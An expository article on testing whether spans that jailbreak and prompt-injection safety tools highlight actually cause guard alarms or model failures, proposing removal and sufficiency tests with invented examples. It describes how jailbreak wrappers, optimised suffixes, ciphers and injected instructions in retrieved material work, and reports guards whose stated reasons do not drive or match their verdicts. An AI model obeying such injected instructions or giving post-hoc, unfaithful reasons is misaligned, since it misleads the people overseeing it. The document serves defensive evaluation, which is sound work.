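# Testing whether highlighted trigger spans cause safety failures

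## What a highlighted span claims

Large language models can produce text that their developers want to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon, so developers train them to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt, or input text, that gets the model to comply anyway. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, defines success using a judge, a classifier that checks whether the model's response meets the attacker's harmful goal. The definition uses a probability because a model picks its words partly at random and can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. A single response is therefore weak evidence. The failure rate is more useful because it measures the share of repeated samples from one input that a judge labels as safety failures. A safety failure is either an output that the developer meant the model to withhold or an action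 that follows an attacker's instruction.

Many jailbreaks have two parts. The request is the disallowed thing the attacker asks for. The wrapper is the surrounding text that gets the model to comply, such as a role-play scenario.

In prompt injection, by contrast, a model obeys text that it should have read as data (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). This can happen because the model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the developer's instructions from, say, the contents of an email. Indirect prompt injection targets agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. The attacker's instruction is in material that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a tool result, a support ticket or a web page (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*).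 The user may have done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction. Criminals are reportedly already developing tools for these attacks (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

One common defence is a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. In Wang and colleagues' formula, an attack on a guarded system succeeds only if the guard allows the content and the protected model still produces something that the judge labels harmful. Some guards check only the input. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes a class of small, fast guards for prompt injection that classify a text before it reaches the protected model. Such a guard can flag an attack that would have failed anyway.

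A verdict of "unsafe" alone is of limited use to a reviewer, so some tools also highlight part of the prompt. The highlighted part, called a span, is a continuous stretch of text, from one token to several sentences long. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a guard that returns a verdict together with the words that explain it, so that reviewers and auditors can check why the system blocked a prompt. Descriptions of these tools often use causal language. *GuardNet* (2025), which presents a jailbreak detector, describes its token masks as identifying the regions "responsible for adversarial behavior".

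### Responsible for what?

Highlighting a span can mean that the span caused the guard model to flag the prompt, and that the guard would have passed the prompt or given it a lower score if the span had been different. It can also mean that the span caused the protected model to fail, and that the model would have refused if the span had been different. The guard and the protected model are separate systems with separate training, so a span that changes one model's output need not change the other's. A user appealing a wrongly blocked message needs the claim about the guard, while an engineer repairing the weakness behind a successful attack needs the claim about the protected model.

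Evidence that a detector relies on the words it highlights is easily mistaken for evidence that those words make a chatbot comply with a prompt. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG's highlights by masking the highest-ranked words and running LEG again on the remaining text. On one dataset, masking three words lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of the largest version of LEG from 87.75 to 37.8. The drop is good evidence that LEG's verdicts depend on the words it highlights. But the experiment didn't include a protected model, so it doesn't show whether those words would have made a chatbot comply.

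False alarms show how much the two claims can differ. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in prompt injections, such as "ignore", and tested several guards on them. None of the four open-source injection guards classified more than 60% of the sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, repeated the test with general-purpose safety guards and found far fewer errors, though several guards made more errors as the number of suspicious words rose. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.77% of sentences with one such word and 10.62% of sentences with three. A highlight on "ignore" may accurately explain why a guard flagged one of these sentences, but it cannot explain a safety failure, because the sentence contains no attack.

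The opposite mismatch arises when an attack works. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, here at the last token of the prompt. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 95.0% of harmful requests in plain form and 72.2% of the same requests inside jailbreak wrappers. For OLMo3-7B, detection fell from 95.0% to 63.6%. Doda then applied the probes to earlier tokens in the prompts they had missed. Wherever Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapper, the probe flagged its tokens.

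A tool that highlighted the highest-scoring tokens would thus tend to mark the request. Yet safety training teaches the model to refuse the plain request, and the attacker adds the wrapper to change that outcome. Doda measured detection but not whether the models complied, so the experiment does not establish which words caused compliance. It also gives a reason for caution about high scores on individual tokens, because flagging every prompt with a high score at any position caught all the jailbreaks but also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless ones.

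Research on models' internal representations may explain the mismatch. *HARC* (2026) examines two models and finds that their representations of a prompt's harmfulness and of the tendency to refuse it diverge in certain layers. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, the words that make a prompt look harmful and the words that stop the model from refusing could be quite different parts of the text.

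### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A highlight is faithful if the model's behaviour depended on the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg treat coloured maps over an input text as testable claims about which parts mattered. They also argue that people should not be involved in judging faithfulness, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know what the model relied on and can only judge whether the highlight looks sensible.

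Highlights can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Similarly, if highlighted prompts help a security team work faster, that does not show that the highlights are faithful.

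The two properties also diverge in measurements. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of scoring the importance of words, using texts in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. On film reviews, scores taken from the model's attention weights (numbers inside the model that govern how much each token draws on the others) agreed best with the human markings. Another method, LIME, agreed less well with people, but removing the words it ranked highly lowered the model's confidence more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) found that highlights that pair up related spans did well on most properties, but with a similar trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one measure of faithfulness.

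Plausibility and faithfulness are especially easy to confuse in safety highlights, because reviewers expect dangerous-sounding words to be marked. LEG has both kinds of score. Islam and Surdeanu trained it on word labels that the language model GPT-4o-mini generated, and a human evaluation found that these labels matched people's judgement well. LEG's best score for reproducing such labels, an F1 of 79.60, therefore measures plausibility. Only the masking test measures faithfulness, and it measures faithfulness to LEG's own verdict.

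Both properties can be matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. Failure rates fit this approach because they show how much a span matters as well as whether it does.

### From correlation to intervention

Li and Liu found their suspicious words partly by comparing word frequencies in a collection of injections with those in a collection of harmless prompts. This comparison shows only that certain words are correlated with attacks. Suppose that attackers who write "ignore" also tend to write elaborate role-play scenarios, and that the scenarios cause all the failures. The model would then fail more often on prompts containing "ignore" than on other prompts, although deleting the word would change nothing.

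To find a cause, one has to change the span and hold the rest of the prompt fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, the do-operator, which marks a value that an experimenter has set as opposed to one that the experimenter has merely observed. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal methods in language model security, use it to define the average causal effect (ACE):

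$$\text{ACE} = \operatorname{E}(Y \mid do(S=1)) - \operatorname{E}(Y \mid do(S=0))$$

Let S be 1 when the highlighted span is in the prompt and 0 when the experimenter has removed it, and let E denote an average over repeated runs. If the outcome Y is 1 for a safety failure and 0 otherwise, each average is a failure rate, and the formula gives the span's effect on the protected model. If Y is instead 1 when the guard raises an alarm, the formula gives the span's effect on the guard. Both claims about a highlight can therefore be tested with the same kind of experiment by recording different outcomes.

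Zhao and colleagues also give a version for single tokens. The experimenter replaces one token with a neutral one, such as a dash, and a judge compares the model's outputs before and after. The score is 1 if the judgement changes and 0 otherwise. This version takes little compute, but it gives the same score to a token whose removal stops a failure and a token whose removal causes one. With random sampling, the judgement can also change even when the token had no effect. Comparing failure rates over many samples avoids both problems.

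Lek and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt alters a guard's verdict on the same response. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guard to classify the response each time. Since the response stayed the same, any change in the verdict had to come from the prompt. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard, compared with 6 points for the guard that Lek and colleagues had built. When the verdict changed, a highlight on words in the response would have pointed to the wrong text. Attention weights cannot replace such an experiment. As Lek and colleagues point out, the weights show which tokens the internal state behind the verdict attends to, and these can differ from the tokens that would change the score.

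### Necessary and sufficient spans

"The span caused the failure" is still ambiguous. It may mean that the span was necessary, so the failure goes away without it, or that the span was sufficient, so the failure occurs even when the other suspect parts of the prompt are removed. A span can be necessary but not sufficient if it works only together with another span. It can be sufficient but not necessary if a second span in the same prompt would also have caused the failure on its own.

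The two meanings lead to two experiments, one that removes the highlighted span and one that keeps only that span. DeYoung and colleagues scored the first as comprehensiveness and the second as sufficiency, and Sun says these are still the common tests of faithfulness for highlights. Sun also warns that such a test may capture only one sort of dependence between the highlight and the output. A good result on one experiment therefore doesn't make the other unnecessary.

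A jailbreak wrapper alone contains no disallowed request, so a model that receives only the wrapper cannot fail in the relevant way, however effective the wrapper is. A test of sufficiency should therefore keep the request and check whether part of the wrapper is enough to cause the failure. A guard can be tested on a span alone, since one word can be enough to trigger it. Li and Liu made use of this by feeding each token in their guard's vocabulary to the guard individually and looking for tokens that it classified as attacks.

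Highlighting also tends to rely on the assumption that each part of an input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this assumption to methods that score parts of an input, without endorsing it. If it held for jailbreaks, the effect of a whole wrapper would be the sum of the effects of its parts, and the choice between removing a span and keeping it would matter much less.

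### A running example

The following example, including its failure rates, is invented to show how the tests behave. It describes two jailbreak prompts by their structure only. Both prompts contain the same request, R. The wrapper of Prompt 1 consists of spans A and B, and the wrapper of Prompt 2 consists of spans C and D. Each row of the table gives the parts that remain in the input and the protected model's failure rate on that input.

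| Parts in the input | Prompt 1 (A, B, R) | Prompt 2 (C, D, R) |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | R: 0.05 | R: 0.05 |
| One wrapper part and the request | A+R: 0.10 | C+R: 0.75 |
| The other wrapper part and the request | B+R: 0.15 | D+R: 0.75 |
| The full prompt | A+B+R: 0.80 | C+D+R: 0.80 |
| Any input without R | 0 | 0 |

A failure rate of 0.80 means that the judge labels 80 of every 100 sampled responses as safety failures. The two full prompts have the same failure rate as each other, and so do the two requests on their own, so those rows don't distinguish the attacks. The attacks differ in the middle rows. In Prompt 1, neither wrapper part has much effect without the other, while in Prompt 2, either part is nearly as effective as both together. A tool that highlights a single span might mark A in Prompt 1 and C in Prompt 2, and the two highlights would look alike to a reviewer.

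## How safety tools choose the spans they highlight

A highlight can mean different things depending on how the tool produced it. Some tools calculate a score for every token in a prompt and mark the tokens with the highest scores. Others are guard models that generate written explanations of their verdicts, including which part of the prompt they flagged.

### Token Highlighter

LEG's highlights explain a guard's verdicts. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) instead takes its scores from the protected model. Earlier researchers observed that successful jailbreaks often get the model to open its response with a phrase of agreement, so the tool looks for the tokens that most influence whether the model agrees.

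It begins with a fixed sentence, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this," and calculates the probability that the model would give this reply to the prompt. The affirmation loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{Affirmation loss} = -\log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here y is the fixed sentence, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and each x is a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A low loss means the model is likely to agree.

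The tool then scores each token by the size of a gradient:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \rVert_2$$

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of agreement changes when the numbers in one token's embedding change slightly. The norm reduces this gradient to a single number. Token Highlighter ranks the tokens by this number and marks the top fraction, α, which Hu and colleagues set to 0.25 for their main results.

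In the last step, soft removal, the tool multiplies the embedding of each marked token by a number β between 0, which erases the token, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. The model then responds to the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues used a β of 0.3 for one model and 0.5 for the other. They shrank the embeddings instead of deleting the tokens because earlier work had found that deletion made responses to harmless queries considerably worse. The whole procedure needs only one extra forward and backward pass through the model.

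Hu and colleagues call the marked tokens "jailbreak-critical". The causal claim is that these tokens make the protected model agree, and that the model would fail less often if they had less influence.

The score alone doesn't establish this. A norm has no sign, so a token that makes the model less likely to agree can score as high as one that makes it more likely to. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but shrinking an embedding to 30% of its size is a large change. In Prompt 2 of the running example, where either C or D is nearly enough, a small change to C might barely affect the model because D is still there, and both spans could get low scores. The fixed sentence also contains nothing harmful. A model could produce it in reply to a question about cooking, so the score measures what agreement depends on, whether or not the agreement is a safety failure.

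### What soft removal showed

The evidence for the claim comes from the last step, an intervention. Hu and colleagues applied six kinds of attack to 100 harmful requests. One attack appends a string of optimised tokens to the request, one puts the request in a fixed template, one places a long invented dialogue before it, and three use software to rewrite it. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that lead to a safety failure, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard 2. Unlike the failure rate, the attack success rate is an average over many different prompts.

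On Vicuna-7B, Token Highlighter lowered the average success rate of the six attacks from 0.730 to 0.142. Gradient Cuff lowered it to 0.243, the best result among competing defences that kept responses to harmless questions good. Llama-2-7B-Chat was hard to jailbreak even without a defence, and all the competing defences brought the rate close to zero, so its results are weaker evidence about the choice of tokens.

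Damaging a quarter of any prompt could cause a drop of this size, so Hu and colleagues also applied soft removal to randomly chosen tokens as a control. They conclude from the comparison that the gradient is an effective way to choose tokens. This is the paper's most useful result for deciding whether to trust the highlights, because it ties the benefit to the tool's choice of tokens. But random tokens come from all over the prompt, including the request, while the tool's marks may cluster in one part of the wrapper. The comparison therefore can't show whether the marked tokens matter more than unmarked tokens in the same part.

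Soft removal can also stop an attack by making the prompt hard to follow. A further experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some idea of this risk. They combined their tool with Self Reminder, a defence that adds a safety reminder to the model's standing instructions, and varied β. The win rate in the table measures quality on harmless questions, as the share of the model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older reference model.

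| Soft removal | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Self Reminder only) | 0.427 | 0.684 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| β = 0.4 | 0.248 | 0.599 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.328 |

Attack success falls most steeply between 0.4 and 0.3, and by then the win rate has lost about a fifth of its original value. Some of the attacks at 0.3 may have failed because the model refused, and others because it could no longer make sense of the prompt. Both kinds of failure lower the attack success rate, but only the refusals fit the explanation that the marked words had been overriding the model's safety training.

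Three examples are the only evidence that the highlights work as explanations. In a prompt with an optimised suffix, the tool marked only text inside the suffix. In prompts that software had rewritten, it marked familiar devices such as a role for the model to play, a fictional task and an instruction to begin by agreeing. These choices are plausible, but three examples are too few to show how often the tool marks the request rather than the text wrapped around it.

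The experiments support the claim that weakening all the marked tokens at once prevents many failures on Vicuna, and works better than weakening a random group of tokens. They don't show whether any particular marked phrase matters, which is what a reviewer reading a highlight usually wants to know. They also don't show whether weakening a much smaller group would have worked as well, or whether the marked part of a wrapper would cause the failure on its own.

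### A quarter of every prompt

Because α is fixed, Token Highlighter marks ten tokens in a prompt of 40 and a hundred in a prompt of 400. It does this whether or not the prompt contains an attack, so the presence of a highlight is no sign of one. In some harmless queries and some harmful requests without a wrapper, Hu and colleagues found highlights on words such as "How", "What" and "Please" and on question marks and full stops. This fits the definition of the score, since these tokens make a text a question or a request, and agreement makes sense only as an answer to one.

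Highlighting a fixed share of the tokens also misleads in attacks. A tool that highlights a quarter of a 400-token prompt marks 100 tokens. If only 20 tokens cause the failure, at least 80 of the marked tokens play no part in it. If 200 tokens contribute, at least half of them go unmarked. The number of highlighted tokens therefore doesn't indicate how many tokens caused the failure.

Choosing a smaller share of tokens doesn't remove the problem. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which presents a defence against instructions hidden in images, also uses gradients to choose tokens but masks only 5% of them. In its experiments, masking more added little protection and made the model worse at harmless tasks. These results are a good reason for a defence to stop at 5%, but they don't measure how many tokens an attack needs.

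The same experiments suggest that scores that depend on how a response begins are less reliable when the attacked and normal responses start with the same token. In that case, masking left an attack success rate of 30.91% with a gradient taken from the model's output scores and 24.55% with one taken from its internal state, compared with 0.91% when the first tokens differed. Token Highlighter's fixed sentence could have a similar problem, because replies to harmless questions also normally begin by agreeing.

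### Tests on newer models

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat date from 2023 and are several generations behind current models. The same three researchers later tested Token Highlighter on four newer models in *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025). Every prompt in this test had already succeeded against an undefended model, so the attack success rate started at 1.00. Token Highlighter lowered it to 0.76 on Mistral-7B, 0.64 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B, an average of 0.48.

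These figures do not show the tool at its strongest. The researchers were introducing another defence, and they adjusted Token Highlighter's settings to give a similar attack success rate. At those settings it barely reduced quality, with an average win rate of 82.91% compared with 83.15% for the undefended models. But on Mistral-7B, about three in four jailbreaks still worked after the tool weakened the tokens it identified as responsible. Either those tokens were not essential or the tool weakened them too little to show whether they were, and an attack success rate can't distinguish between the two. Even these models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the method works on the strongest current models.

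*Attention Slipping* suggests another reason why soft removal works. During a jailbreak, the share of the model's attention on the harmful request falls. As an attack optimised its suffix on Gemma-2-9B, the median share fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 of its level without a wrapper. Stronger soft removal restored some of that attention, and fewer attacks succeeded. If wrapper tokens matter mainly because they draw attention away from the request, weakening the unmarked ones might also help, and the marked tokens would differ less from the rest than the highlight implies.

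Users can also get the highlights without the intervention. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a worked example for a software toolkit, runs only the scoring step, on Qwen2.5-7B, and can score words, phrases or whole sentences. One of its examples is a three-sentence jailbreak that contains a role, a task and the request. The request scores 0.318, the role 0.208 and the task 0.183. These scores cannot show what the model would have done without the role, so they don't establish that the request caused the failure or that the role-play hardly mattered.

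The ranking also depends on whether the tool scores words or phrases. In another of IBM's examples, a request with an optimised suffix, the verb that opens the request ranks ninth of 23 words, while the phrase containing it ranks second of four. The two runs also combine token scores differently. Neither choice has anything to do with the attack, but a reviewer who saw only the top two items would see the verb only in the phrase run.

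### Scores from harm detectors

Other tools take their scores from a detector that reads a model's internal activity. SIREN, the detector in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), learns to classify whole texts by averaging the activity of selected neurons over all tokens and passing the average to a small classifier. Skipping the averaging step gives each token a harmfulness score without further training. As evidence for these scores, the paper shows the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, which again lets a reader judge whether the scores look right.

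The causal claim here is that the marked token raised the detector's score. Even this needs a test, because a token's internal representation also carries information from earlier tokens. A high score at one word may reflect an earlier phrase, so changing only the marked word might barely affect the score.

Like the scores from Doda's probes, highlights of this kind tend to favour the request. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces a detector's score to individual tokens for one role-play attack on three models. Tokens that expressed the harmful intent raised the score on all three, while the role-play template's contribution varied by model. This pattern helps a detector find a disguised request, but it doesn't explain why the attack works.

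### Guard models that write reasons

A guard can also explain its verdict in sentences. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) trains a guard to write reasoning steps and then a verdict. Such a guard might write that a prompt is harmful because it uses a story to disguise a request for a particular thing. Like a highlight, this explanation points to part of the prompt and implies that the guard flagged the prompt because of that part.

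The training gives little assurance that the guard's reasons produce its verdicts. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt, a model's response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps in between. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps. In a second stage, the guard produced several outputs for each difficult case, and the training favoured those with the correct verdict, so a reason counted as good if a correct verdict followed it. A guard can do well under this training by recognising harmful prompts directly and learning to write reasons that suit its verdicts.

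Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, looked for signs that a guard settles its verdict before it writes its reasons. Na compared two versions of a guard, built on the same model and trained on the same data, that differed only in whether they wrote reasons before the verdict. Their F1 scores were nearly identical, at 81.35 with reasons and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasons again, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe to read the verdict from the guard's internal state at the moment of decision, then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard has largely settled its verdict before it writes the reasons. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that rewriting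 the reasons of a guard that handles text and images changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

The rewriting test is weaker than it looks because two sets of reasons that the same guard writes about the same prompt will usually support the same verdict. The verdict should therefore stay the same even if it depends entirely on the reasons. A better test would insert reasons for the opposite verdict and check whether the verdict changes. The equal accuracy shows that a guard can do without reasons, but a guard that has them may still use them. The probe is the most direct evidence of the three, although a verdict that can be read early may still change.

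Some guards list the phrases that made a prompt unsafe only after they have labelled it. ARBITER, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), generates arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, weighs them, gives a label and then lists the phrases. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the list cannot have influenced the label. The phrases themselves may have, since they were already in the prompt, and Islam and colleagues report that the guard's decisions do rely on them. They also note that reasoning guards generally come without such an analysis.

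ARBITER learned to list phrases from the same kind of word labels as LEG, and its agreement with those labels measures how plausible its lists are. That plausibility did not depend on ARBITER's reasoning. Versions trained to give only a label and a list matched the word labels about as well on familiar kinds of data, with F1 scores of 79.00 against ARBITER's 78.07 on one dataset and 69.32 against 69.19 on another.

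*RealGuard* (2026) separates the explanation from the verdict. The guard reasons internally without writing anything, and a separately trained decoder writes an explanation when a reviewer asks for one. This saves time on prompts that nobody will review. *RealGuard* acknowledges that an explanation being useful for review does not show that it is causally faithful, and that fluent explanations can support incorrect decisions.

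That warning applies to the evidence for GuardReasoner's explanations. Liu and colleagues took cases in which the guard disagreed with the official labels and asked three people to relabel them, showing them the guard's predictions and explanations. Agreement was 93.8%, and with the corrected labels the largest version's F1 score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. The explanations may well have exposed real labelling errors, but people who see a guard's argument before they decide may also be persuaded by it. Either way, the exercise measured how the explanations affected people and did not test what the guard relied on.

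The reason a guard gives for its verdict is sometimes false. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guards that judge images along with text. They found that the guards often cited things that were not in the image, or described the content correctly but misjudged what it meant for safety. Larger or more accurate guards did not consistently make fewer of these errors, so a correct verdict does not show that the stated reason is correct. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that most evaluations mainly measure the accuracy of the final decision. That measure cannot detect when a guard reaches the right decision for a reason that conflicts with its own policy.

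### Reasons that the protected model reads

*RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends against prompt injection by having the protected model analyse retrieved material before it answers the user. It divides the material into numbered sentences and attaches a small extra component to the model. While the component is switched on, the model writes an analysis that names the injected sentences and describes the threat. The component is then switched off, and the model answers the user with the analysis still in its context. To produce the training analyses, software extracted the instruction from the planted text and inserted it into templates, with one set of templates for each type of attack.

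RedVisor highlights sentences it identifies as inserted instructions. Like other tools that locate injected instructions, it is scored on how well its highlights match the planted text. A correctly highlighted instruction does not necessarily cause a safety failure. Without any defence, the simplest attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, a tool would be right to highlight the planted sentence, but no safety failure occurred.

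The written analysis does affect the protected model. When Liu and colleagues added a correct analysis to the context by hand, the attack success rate fell to 0% for three models and five types of attack. This shows that the warning works, but not that it works because it identifies the right sentence. One could test this by giving the model an analysis that attributes the attack to a harmless sentence. If the attacks still failed, a general warning would be enough, and the defence's success would not be evidence that the highlight was correct.

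## Removing the span

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's behaviour changes when the highlighted span is deleted. DeYoung and colleagues defined it for classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label for a text:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here x is the text, r is the highlighted part, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to label j, its prediction for the full text. If a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed, the comprehensiveness of those words is 0.50. A score near zero means that removing the words barely changes the classifier's confidence. A negative score means that removing them makes it more confident, which would be odd if they were the reason for its decision.

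The formula works unchanged for a guard that gives a probability that a prompt is unsafe. A protected model gives no such probability, so the failure rate, F, takes its place:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(S) = F(x) - F(x \setminus S)$$

This score is the average causal effect of the span S when the rest of the prompt stays the same. It can't be larger than F(x), so if a prompt causes failures 30% of the time and the span is responsible for all of them, the score is only 0.30. Both failure rates should therefore be reported with the score.

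Negative scores are less surprising here than in film reviews, because a wrapper may contain a phrase that the model has learned to associate with attacks, and deleting that phrase can make the model more willing to comply. A span can also have opposite effects on the guard and the protected model. Zhao and colleagues describe a defence called erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. It helps when the deleted tokens were hiding a harmful request from the filter. Those tokens have negative comprehensiveness for the filter, even if they cause the protected model to comply.

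In the running example, both full prompts have a failure rate of 0.80, and the scores are as follows:

| Prompt | Deleted | What remains | Failure rate | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B+R | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | B | A+R | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | R | A+B | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | C | D+R | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | D | C+R | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | C and D | R | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The test supports a highlight on A or B, because Prompt 1 rarely works when either one is deleted. Deleting both C and D stops nearly all the failures, but the test gives almost no support to a highlight on either one, because each is nearly enough to cause the failures without the other.

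### Keeping the request fixed

R, the request, has the highest score in the table, 0.80, but this result is trivial because no wrapper can cause a safety failure without a request. The score does not help explain why this attack got past the model's training.

This matters because many tools tend to highlight the request. A tool that always highlighted the request and never the wrapper would get the highest possible comprehensiveness on every prompt. To test an explanation of the jailbreak, the experimenter has to keep the request word for word and delete only the highlighted parts of the wrapper, even when a single highlight covers some of both.

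Deleting the whole wrapper gives a baseline for how often the model complies with the plain request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain form and then transformed by jailbreak attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference the resilience gap. For attacks that only surround the request with text, it is the comprehensiveness of the whole wrapper, averaged over many prompts.

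The gap varied greatly with the subject of the request. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so the attacks accounted for most of the unsafe responses. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. A tool that attributed an unsafe response to the wrapper would often have been wrong there, because the models responded unsafely at least as often to the plain requests. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) avoided this problem by including only pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbreak.

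The judge should also see the same request in every condition. Lek and colleagues found that a guard's verdict on a response can change when only the accompanying prompt changes. If the judge reads the edited prompt, deleting a suspicious phrase might lower the measured failure rate without changing what the model writes. Maple and colleagues assess responses to disguised prompts against the original request, and this method would also suit a removal test.

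Some attacks make it hard to remove the trigger without also removing the request. When an attacker encodes the request in a cipher, for example, the request and its disguise are the same text, so deleting one deletes the other. An experimenter can still compare the encoded request with the plain one, but this tests the encoding as a whole and can't show that a highlighted part of it caused the failure.

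### Averaging over several sizes

Tools such as Token Highlighter rank tokens, and the length of the highlight depends on where the tool cuts off the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues first used a single cut-off for each dataset, equal to the average length of the passages that people had marked. To reduce the dependence on that choice, they also deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results:

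$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

B is the set of sizes, and rₖ contains the highest-ranked tokens up to size k. No tokens are removed at k = 0, so that term is zero, and with five sizes the average can't exceed five-sixths. DeYoung and colleagues call this measure the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Replacing each probability with a failure rate adapts the measure to a protected model.

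The average can hide the very thing a reviewer wants to know. Suppose two tools rank the tokens of the same 400-token wrapper, and the full prompt has a failure rate of 0.80. In this invented example, deleting the highest-ranked tokens gives these failure rates:

| Wrapper tokens deleted | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
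| 200 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Averaged comprehensiveness | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The first tool found four tokens that account for half the failures, but it ranked the rest poorly. The second tool found nothing useful in its top four tokens, but removing its top 80 lowers the failure rate to that of the plain request. The separate failure rates, unlike their average, show that the first tool is much better for a reviewer who sees only a short highlight.

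Averaged deletion tests remain in use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, deletes ranked tokens in up to 20 steps, because deleting them one by one would require a separate run for each. It leaves the fixed formatting around the user's message in place, which is a sensible precaution in a safety test too. It also keeps the model's original output, because it aims to explain that output. A test of a safety failure has to show what the model would have written without the span, so the model must write new responses after every deletion.

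### Sorting the responses

Like soft removal, deletion can stop an attack either by restoring refusals or by making the prompt too hard to follow. The model may also give a harmless answer, for instance by writing the story that the wrapper asked for and leaving out the disallowed content. The following invented counts show two ways in which deleting A could lower the failure rate of Prompt 1 from 0.80 to 0.15:

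| Response | Full prompt | Without A, case 1 | Without A, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 15 | 15 |
| Refusal | 17 | 79 | 12 |
| Harmless answer | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Incoherent | 1 | 1 | 55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.65 in both cases. In case 1, refusals replaced the harmful responses, as expected if A had been overriding the model's safety training. In case 2, the model refuses less often after the deletion, and most of the drop in harmful responses comes from responses that make no sense. The deletion damaged the prompt, and the result is not evidence that A had been suppressing a refusal.

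Confusion can also look like safety in published results. Three of the eight models in Maple and colleagues' benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the transformed prompts, or the judge may have failed to understand the responses. The benchmark's results don't show which explanation is correct. Attacks that encode the request had low success rates, and Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have been unable to decode it.

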